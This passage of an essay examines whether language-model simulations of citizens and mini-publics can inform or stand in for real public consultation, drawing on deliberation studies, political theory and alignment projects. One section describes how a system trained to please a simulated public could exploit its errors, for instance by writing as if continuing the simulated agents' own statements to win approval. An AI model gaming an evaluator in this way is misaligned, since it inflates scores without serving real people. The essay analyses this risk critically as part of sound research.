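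However, all of these scores came from models. One model predicted how much each participant would agree with a statement, and another judged how similar the statements were. No participant read a statement based on simulated criticisms and said whether they accepted it. The experiment also covers only one mediator and one way of valuing outcomes, while the definition is based on the worst case across all relevant mediators and ways of valuing outcomes. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling anything a representative. They intend their simulated representatives for testing decision procedures and don't propose replacing people in real decisions.

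The results are encouraging for the narrow task of predicting how someone will react to a draft when you already have their opinion. They don't show whether simulated people can persuade one another, because participants in these discussions couldn't hear each other.

### Agents that change their minds alone

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), a team in South Korea, tested persuasion directly. They had six language models play Korean citizens and debate policy questions, such as which kind of housing support to expand in response to the country's low birth rate. Six agents, three on each side, spoke in turn for three rounds. The transcripts looked like good deliberation, in that agents answered one another's points, gave more reasons as they went on, and changed sides over 40% of the time.

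The researchers then ran the same agents in a "sealed monologue," where each agent saw only its own earlier statements. Between 39% and 44% of agents changed sides, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 50% in the debates. For five of the six models, the average final split was nearly the same as in the debates. On whether to put the environment ahead of economic growth, for example, an average of 5.7 of the six GPT-6 Sol agents ended up on the environmental side, with or without a debate.

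Other agents had some influence, mostly on the question that most divided the personas. People can also change their minds by thinking alone, so a similar amount of change with and without discussion doesn't prove that the simulation failed. But a developer who saw only the debates would have attributed the changes to the discussion, even though most of them also happened without it.

The agents' willingness to change sides depended on a single line in the prompt. About half of the GPT-6 Sol agents changed sides when the prompt didn't mention their starting position, but almost none did when it included one reminder of it. The designer of a simulated mini-public could therefore make its members persuadable or stubborn without intending to, and a reader of the transcript couldn't tell. Debates in which nobody changed sides scored about as well for quality as those in which many did.

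Jang and colleagues also compared the models with a real deliberation. In 2017 the South Korean government asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered surveys at the start, after studying the arguments, and after a three-day meeting. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' records of age, sex, province, occupation and party, and put them through a shortened version of the process. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, leaving out the undecided.

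| | At the start | After reading the arguments | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

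The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping it. The closest simulated panel was ten points off after discussion, while predicting that the real panel would end where it began would have been off by only 2.2 points. All the models could name the real outcome when the researchers asked directly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors.

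The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. The agents read two short summaries, while the real panel heard experts and questioned them. Five facts are also much less than the page or two that Leike has in mind, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Most importantly, the researchers relied on prompts, while Leike would train the model on recorded deliberations. The study is strong evidence against simulating a mini-public with personas and a prompt. It is still unclear whether training on recordings would fix the problem, and the work by Jarrett and colleagues gives only partial reason to hope so.

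### When the developer's values come back

Developers want a simulated public partly so that they don't have to impose their own values. But they have already post-trained the model that simulates the public, and post-training shifts a model's answers to opinion surveys. If a developer trains its next system on the simulated public's conclusions, it may be passing on its own earlier choices as if they were the public's.

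Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe the basic mechanism in a theoretical model. A representative starts with an assumption μ about what people in general want. After a person with preference θ has revealed something about themselves, the representative's expected position is

λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. If the average resident scores the entry fee 7 out of 10, the model's starting assumption is 4 and λ is 0.5, the simulated average will be 5.5. Adding more residents doesn't help, because the same assumption pulls all of them.

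It also affects people unequally. Someone whose views match the model's assumption is well represented without revealing anything, while someone with unusual views has to spend time and give up privacy to get the same result. Chen and colleagues find that two people on opposite sides of the assumption will reveal more than two on the same side, because each wants to stop the other from moving the decision away from their own view. Two people on the same side can each rely on what the other reveals.

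A strong starting assumption seems to have shaped the Korean debates. On six of seven questions, groups of GPT-6 Sol agents reached about the same final position whether they began united on one side, united on the other or evenly split. On five of the seven, the public's view lay outside the range of the groups' final positions.

The effects of post-training may also be hard to correct. Agarwal and colleagues found that their training moved models towards a country's real values on most subjects but hardly at all on gender equality. They think safety training may be the reason, since matching some countries more closely would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. Many people would be glad that the models didn't change, but that was the developer's decision, so the simulated public's answers don't reflect only what people think. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue more generally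 in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that standard alignment training may narrow the range of views a model gives.

The effect can build up when each generation of a model plays the public for the next. Suppose 60% of people hold some view and the first model gets this exactly right. In each generation, the simulated public's answer is λ parts fresh human evidence and 1 − λ parts the previous model's view, and post-training then adds d percentage points. The view eventually settles at

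60 + d/λ.

If d is 1 and λ is 0.2, the error grows from one point in the first generation towards five. If each generation includes more human evidence, so that λ is 0.5, the error never exceeds two points. With no human evidence, it keeps growing until something else stops it. The degree of circularity therefore depends on how much new information from people enters each generation. Leike's proposal includes some, because he would repeat the recordings as society changes, while the invented groups that wrote chatbot rules for one another add none.

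### Training a system to please a simulated public

A simulated public that is accurate enough for a survey may not be accurate enough to train on. A survey researcher asks about answers that already exist, whereas a developer training a model searches for the answers that score best, and this search favours answers that the simulation overrates.

Suppose a chatbot can give many replies to the question about the entry fee. Real approval of these replies averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Simulated approval is accurate on average, but its error on each reply also has a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer keeps the reply with the highest simulated approval.

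| Replies tried | Simulated approval of the winner | Real approval of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 55% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 77% | 64% |

About half of the apparent improvement is error, and the gap between simulated and real approval widens as the search gets longer. Real approval still rises because the errors in this example are random and fairly small. If the simulation greatly overestimates approval for some kind of reply, a long enough search will probably find that kind of reply, and real approval may then fall.

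Jang and colleagues found a possible weakness of this kind. They showed agents the same argument against their current view but varied who had supposedly made it. Among GPT-6 Sol agents, 18% changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant, and 93% did when it was attributed to the agent itself. A system that learned to persuade these agents might learn to write as if it were continuing their own earlier statements, which would raise its approval score without making its answers more acceptable to people.

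Statistical correction with a human sample wouldn't catch this if the developer measured the error on typical replies. The average error on those replies is zero in the table, so there would be nothing to subtract. The developer needs real people to judge the winning replies, and to judge new ones after each round of training.

### Asking real people

Developers have also asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write the principles for a chatbot (Anthropic, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2023). Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The organisers combined the results into a "constitution", a written list of principles for how a model should behave, and trained a model on it.

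The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. They put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and tended to describe behaviour to encourage rather than behaviour to avoid. The model trained on the public's principles did as well as the one trained on Anthropic's in tests of mathematics and language, and showed less bias across nine social categories. Users found the two equally helpful and harmless. Public input did not obviously reduce the model's quality, at least in a model of that time.

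OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how it intends the models to behave. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), participants largely agreed with the document, and the company made some changes where they didn't. A follow-up post says participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer and rate how much each one mattered to them, from 0 to 10. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI calls this kind of feedback a continuing investment.

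The half overlap in Anthropic's project and the broad agreement in OpenAI's may partly reflect what each company asked. Anthropic's participants proposed principles, while OpenAI compared people's views with rules it had already written. People may accept a rule they would never have thought of, and a survey about existing rules is less likely to reveal a missing one. The projects also differed in their participants and documents, so this is only a possible explanation. Still, it suggests that the organiser has a good deal of influence even when all the participants are real people.

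Voting on short statements or rating answers takes less thought than a mini-public's days of study and argument, so both projects' results are closer to what people say now than to what they would conclude after reflection. The projects also produce general principles, so Leike's problem of applying them to millions of cases remains.

Generative social choice uses language models to extend what real participants have said. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) explains the method, which Fish and colleagues developed. Participants write statements, rate some of them and answer questions about their values. A language model uses this information to predict how each person would rate any other statement, and to write new statements that should attract more support, whereas ordinary voting can only choose among options somebody has already proposed. The method then selects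 a small set of statements that represents the participants in proportion to their numbers. If 100 people are to have five statements, any 20 who would all strongly support the same statement are a large enough group that the method must not ignore them.

Afterwards, the researchers showed the results to real people. On abortion policy, 84% said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is better evidence than Jarrett and colleagues had, because people judged the outcome themselves. But it doesn't show that they would accept the whole set of statements as a basis for policy, and a vague statement may please people who would disagree about its details.

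A related project that Lazar and Manuali describe starts with live discussion. Participants can't read every statement, so software estimates how they would have voted on the ones they missed. A model drafts policies from the statements that divide people least, and experts and participants then revise the drafts before a public vote. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, note that governments, companies and non-profit organisations already use technology to support deliberation, so AI developers could build on existing work.

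These methods give a model a much easier task than inventing a citizen. The model fills gaps between things a real person has said, and the researchers can ask that person whether it guessed correctly. It can still be wrong about a participant who said little, for the reason Chen and colleagues give, but a few follow-up questions would reveal the error.

Leike's proposal could work in a similar way. He imagines a button in ChatGPT that lets a user challenge an answer by starting a simulated mini-public, whose discussion the user could read or even join. If the mini-public disagreed with the answer, the user could send the case to human reviewers, who might add it to the training data. Reviewers would spend some time on good answers that the mini-public had wrongly rejected. Bad answers that it approved would go uncorrected, so the developer would also need people to review a random sample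 of approved answers.

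## Whether a simulation can speak for the people it imitates

Better data, better models and human reviewers might one day remove most of the errors described so far. If they removed all of them, a simulated public would always give the answer the real one would have given. The council could then learn the result of a referendum on the entry fee in an afternoon, but it would still have to decide whether it could skip the referendum itself.

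### An election with one voter

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", set in 2008, only one American votes. A computer called Multivac chooses Norman Muller, an Indiana clerk, because he is "the most representative American". According to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, Multivac already has most of the information it needs. It questions Norman for three hours to check a few attitudes, then works out who has won every election in the country. The only question he later remembers is about the price of eggs. Morris (2025), in *AI can't replace polling*, argues that AI polls are moving opinion research, though not yet government, towards Asimov's dystopia.

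Nobody in the story can tell whether Multivac is right, because there are no ordinary elections left to compare it with. We can test the principle more fairly by imagining a predictor that has forecast every election result for fifty years, correct to the last vote. The government still holds real elections in a few randomly chosen districts to check it, and relies on its predictions everywhere else.

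Voters would keep some influence if a predictor replaced elections, since politicians would have much the same reasons to behave well. For example, a mayor who let the bus service collapse would still lose office, because the predictor would take residents' anger into account.

But a vote helps decide who governs, as well as reporting a preference. Suppose 500 residents tick the wrong box by mistake. In a survey, the pollster would correct those errors if possible, but in an election they normally count as valid votes. If they change the result, the candidate who received them takes office, even though those voters meant to choose someone else. Similarly, a landlord has no lease until the tenant signs it, even if the landlord is certain that the tenant will.

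Residents would also depend on whoever ran the predictor. Even if it had always been right, the next operator could alter a result, and the random checks would probably miss a change in a single district. With paper ballots, rival parties can watch the count.

### Resembling people and acting for them

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished "descriptive" from "formalistic" representation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, a descriptive representative resembles the people represented and is judged by how accurate the resemblance is. A formalistic representative holds a position through a recognised procedure, such as an election, and the people represented can hold that person to account.

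Formal representation and an accurate picture of voters' views can each exist without the other. A member of parliament who misjudges her voters on every issue still formally represents them until they remove her. A perfect simulation of those voters doesn't formally represent them, because they never appointed it and can't dismiss it. Pitkin later pointed out that a map also makes a city "present", in a very different sense of the word. Even an accurate map doesn't give the mapmaker authority to act for the city.

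Resembling the public sometimes seems to give a group authority. Members of a citizens' assembly aren't elected, but people trust them partly because they are a cross-section of the public. However, a public body also sets up the lottery that selects them, and every eligible citizen has a chance of being chosen. Leike's simulated mini-publics would keep the cross-section without giving any citizen that chance.

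Some newer theories allow for unelected representatives, such as charities that speak for refugees. Saward's *The representative claim* treats representation as a claim that someone makes, and Andrew Rehfeld's theory counts someone as a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. By Rehfeld's standard, a simulated public might become a representative just because officials and journalists treated it as one, much as Axios's readers briefly took simulated answers for a poll. This explains how a simulation could become a representative, but not whether it should be one.

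Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, argues that instead of relying on the threat of removal, people can choose a representative who already wants what they want. This supports the case for letting a simulation speak for people, because an accurate digital twin would fit that description better than any politician. In her model, however, people choose their representative, keep some power to punish, and can expect the representative to explain its decisions.

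A resident could meet these conditions by appointing her own twin. She might let it answer council consultations, check its answers, and overrule or dismiss it when she disagreed. The twin would then be like the proxy a British voter can appoint to vote for them. Its accuracy would be a good reason to appoint it, but its authority to speak for her would come from the appointment. If a council built the same twin from her records without asking her, it would be just as accurate but would not have that authority.

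### What people lose when nobody asks them

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants in research and product development with AI. Fourteen cited speed as a reason, eight cited cost, eight cited more diverse data, and six cited protecting participants from harm. The paper accepts that better models might fix many of the technical problems, but argues that replacing participants would still conflict with the reasons for involving people at all.

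1. Taking part gives people some power over a project, as well as giving the project information about them.
2. A simulation can supply the information, but the people it imitates don't control it.
3. Replacing people with a simulation therefore takes power away from them, even if every simulated answer is right.

Human participants can withhold data, drop out, complain and resist. They can also tell a regulator or a newspaper if they see something unethical.

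The first premise is true of a citizens' assembly that can rewrite the entry fee. It is much weaker for an ordinary survey, where the pollster chooses the questions and the respondent can only answer or hang up. But hanging up is a real power, and nearly all Americans use it when a pollster calls. A simulation produces answers on their behalf anyway. Weighting a survey similarly lets those who answered count for those who didn't, but it doesn't present people who refused as having been interviewed.

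Agnew and colleagues don't rule out all replacement of human participants. People might prefer not to do the work of taking part, so researchers should ask them. Participants could also help set a project's aims and keep checking whether their substitutes reflect their concerns.

They also argue that a researcher who sees someone choose 2 on a seven-point scale interprets the answer partly by imagining being in that person's place. If an alien bumped the mouse, the computer might also record a 2, but the researcher would have no grounds for calling it a preference. Language models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, but it is still doubtful that a researcher can imagine being in a model's place. This objection is weak when officials want to predict how many people will oppose the fee, but stronger when they want to know why, because a persona's explanation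 may not be anyone's actual reason.

### Portraits drawn by outsiders

Inaccurate simulation does another kind of harm. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, while others imitated members of a group they didn't belong to. The researchers checked which set of answers the models' personas resembled more.

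Six measures of similarity on each of the four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. When asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today, the personas gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On immigration, GPT-4's persona with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border, which is an unlikely starting point for a blind person's views on the subject.

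The likely cause is that online text rarely identifies its author's background. When a text does mention a group, an outsider may well have written it. Training also rewards a model for the most probable wording, which makes the members of a group it imitates sound alike. All four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. Raising the randomness setting made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

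Wang and colleagues connect this to a long history of outsiders speaking for disabled people. Caretakers of autistic people, for example, have pressed for medical treatment while autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. The researchers argue that misrepresenting people does more harm when they already struggle to be heard, because they have fewer chances to correct it.

This objection depends more on error than the others do, and some remedies reduced the error. Using names typical of Black Americans often produced more realistic answers than using the label "Black person", and the interview-based twins in Park and colleagues' work relied less on stereotypes than demographic personas did. If the simulations became accurate, the harm from misrepresentation would disappear, but the groups would still have reason to object that someone else was choosing when they "spoke" and what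 they "spoke" about.

### Opinions that don't exist yet

A simulation can only be accurate about a question that has an answer. Recht asks whether a poll measures a quantity that already exists or forecasts an outcome that hasn't happened yet. "The share of likely voters who would choose this candidate today" is much less definite than a count of ballots, and he doubts that anyone has satisfactorily explained what it means to measure public opinion.

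If the electrician has never thought about the entry fee, a model that predicts "oppose" may correctly forecast his answer to a telephone survey. But that forecast doesn't measure an opinion he already holds, and his answer might change after ten minutes with a neighbour who takes the bus.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens need to take part in forming public opinion and that no smaller group can do it for them. Her argument is partly against giving citizens' assemblies the power to decide. Once the members have studied an issue, she argues, they no longer think like the people they were drawn from. Everyone else would have to obey their decision without having heard the reasons that persuaded them, which she regards as blind deference. She would rather use assemblies to prompt a wider public debate.

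This argument applies more strongly to a simulated assembly than to a real one, because the simulation hasn't persuaded any citizens. Even a perfect prediction that 60% of residents would support the fee after a month of debate would not mean that 60% support it now. If new cameras went up on their streets because of that prediction, residents would be living with a policy based on a consensus they had never reached.

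The argument has less force for minor decisions. A city makes hundreds of them a year without public debate, and few residents want to spend a month in meetings about parking signs. Discussion also doesn't always shift the balance of opinion. On South Korea's panel on nuclear reactors, that balance ended close to where it began. But discussion may matter most for people who start out undecided.

### Publishing a figure can change it

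Political leaders influence what people think about, and they may now get their impression of the public from a simulation. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigning, told Karpas that if leaders reflect this impression back to the public, the resulting shared reality will be artificial at its core.

A simple formula shows how an error could partly come true. Suppose 42% of residents support the entry fee, and a simulation reports a different figure. If some people move towards what they believe is the majority view, then

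new support = 42 + b × (published figure − 42),

where b is the strength of this effect. If the published figure is 52% and b is 0.2 (an invented value), support rises to 44%. A pollster who checked afterwards would find an error of 8 points instead of the original 10, so the simulation would look better than it was. If the council published a new simulation each month, always 10 points above current opinion, support would settle at about 44.5%.

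People may also react against a reported majority, which would make b negative. In this formula, an accurate figure changes nothing, so the harm comes from error. In practice, accurate figures can matter too, for instance when tactical voters use them to judge which candidates have a chance.

Ordinary polls can have all these effects, but a mistaken simulation could shift opinion even though no resident had expressed the view it reports. That shift would also make the simulation harder to judge afterwards. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* describes a similar problem with politicians. If they shape their voters' preferences, those preferences are no longer an independent standard for judging what the politicians do.

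### Replies to the objections

Defenders of simulations can point out that pollsters rely on models too, and Recht suspects that many pollsters could forecast an election about as well without their interviews. Stromer-Galley says that focus groups with real people never captured public opinion perfectly. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts polls as measurements but dismisses simulations as fiction. Polls and simulations still aren't equivalent, because people in an interview can report something that no earlier data suggested.

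Many people also go unheard now, and simulating their views can be better than having no account of them. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* notes that a model can answer questions nobody has asked before, generate data on groups too small to poll well, and respond to follow-up questions immediately. Suppose a council has never spoken to a night worker. If a simulation of one produces a question about how to get home at 5 a.m. without driving, officials might check the bus timetable and discover a real problem.

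The simulation brings more people into the decision if the officials then visit the hospital and talk to its night staff. But officials could instead record that they have "consulted" night workers, which would make leaving them out easier to defend. The model may also have been trained on little text by the people it imitates. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, so those people's own words are unlikely to be in the training data.

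The best reply to the objection about authorisation is that most users don't claim any authority for a simulation. A councillor who reads a simulated debate before a meeting hasn't replaced the residents, just as reading a novel about taxi drivers doesn't replace the drivers. This reply holds as long as the simulation is used only as advice. If the council followed the simulation's results in 50 votes out of 50, residents could fairly conclude that the simulation was determining the outcome.

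### How the objections vary with the use

Using a simulation to help draft questions raises the fewest problems. Real residents still answer the final version, so nobody loses a say, and nobody publishes the simulated answers. Flattening still matters a little, because personas that sound alike will miss some of the ways residents could misunderstand a question. Wang and colleagues found that giving GPT-4 random personal details, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal, produced at least as wide a range of answers as giving it labels such as race and gender.

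Campaign research is riskier. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups, based first on the party's purpose. A party must listen to real people if it wants to learn how voters form and defend their views, because those views emerge from live discussion. If it only wants to compare messages, it may use a simulation, under conditions that get stricter as the consequences of a mistake get more serious.

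| Purpose | Cost of a mistake | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how views form | Any | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |
| Compare messages | Low: internal ideas only | Personas from a prompt or from voter data |
| Compare messages | Moderate: limited, reversible choices | Personas from voter data, with a check against people |
| Compare messages | High: advertising or targeting voters | A simulation corrected with people, then live groups or experiments before launch |

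The evidence on simulated focus groups supports this caution. *Focus Agent* (2024) found that simulated participants expressed opinions similar to those of human groups, but Novelli and colleagues note that the simulated discussions were repetitive and soon stopped producing new ideas. In Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, a test during a British general election, local candidates' statements led four out of five AI personas to switch to a candidate from a different party. Real voters are harder to persuade, so a campaign that relied on these personas would overestimate the effect of its messages. Ipsos itself sees the most value in using AI personas for early creative work.

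The invented example that accompanies the rules shows a gap in them. A party simulates reactions to three messages and drops the third because it attracts little interest. Live groups then prefer the second message to the first, reversing the simulation's ranking. Since the simulation was wrong about those two, it may have been wrong about the third too, but the party never tests that one on people. Including one rejected message in the live groups would provide some protection against this error.

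Novelli and colleagues also worry about "results shopping", where a faction runs simulations until one supports its position, and about staff losing the skill of interpreting real conversations. They would ban some uses however accurate the simulation was, including designing attacks on another party's voters, discouraging people from voting and refining disinformation. The objection to these uses is manipulation, which a more accurate simulation makes worse, and it is separate from the question of whether the simulated voters represent anyone.

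Using simulations to advise officials raises most of the other objections again. Officials may repeat a simulated figure in public, treat it as consultation or stop paying for real consultation. Wang and colleagues cite a warning by Geddes that once prediction is easy, letting people decide for themselves will seem increasingly burdensome. Officials also owe residents an explanation, and a prediction of 58% support is not a reason why a nurse on night shifts should pay the fee. Simulated advice is easiest to defend when it helps officials decide whom to ask and what to ask them, and when they publish it as a prediction that residents can dispute.

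A simulation's authority to decide depends on who gave it that power and who can take it back. An elected council could let a simulation choose between two designs for a parking sign, as it already lets software time the traffic lights, and councillors would still answer for the result. Letting a simulation decide the entry fee might also be legal in some places, but residents would lose their part in a debate about something that affects their daily lives. They could at least vote out the councillors responsible, but if a simulation replaced the election too, they would have no vote to remove it with.
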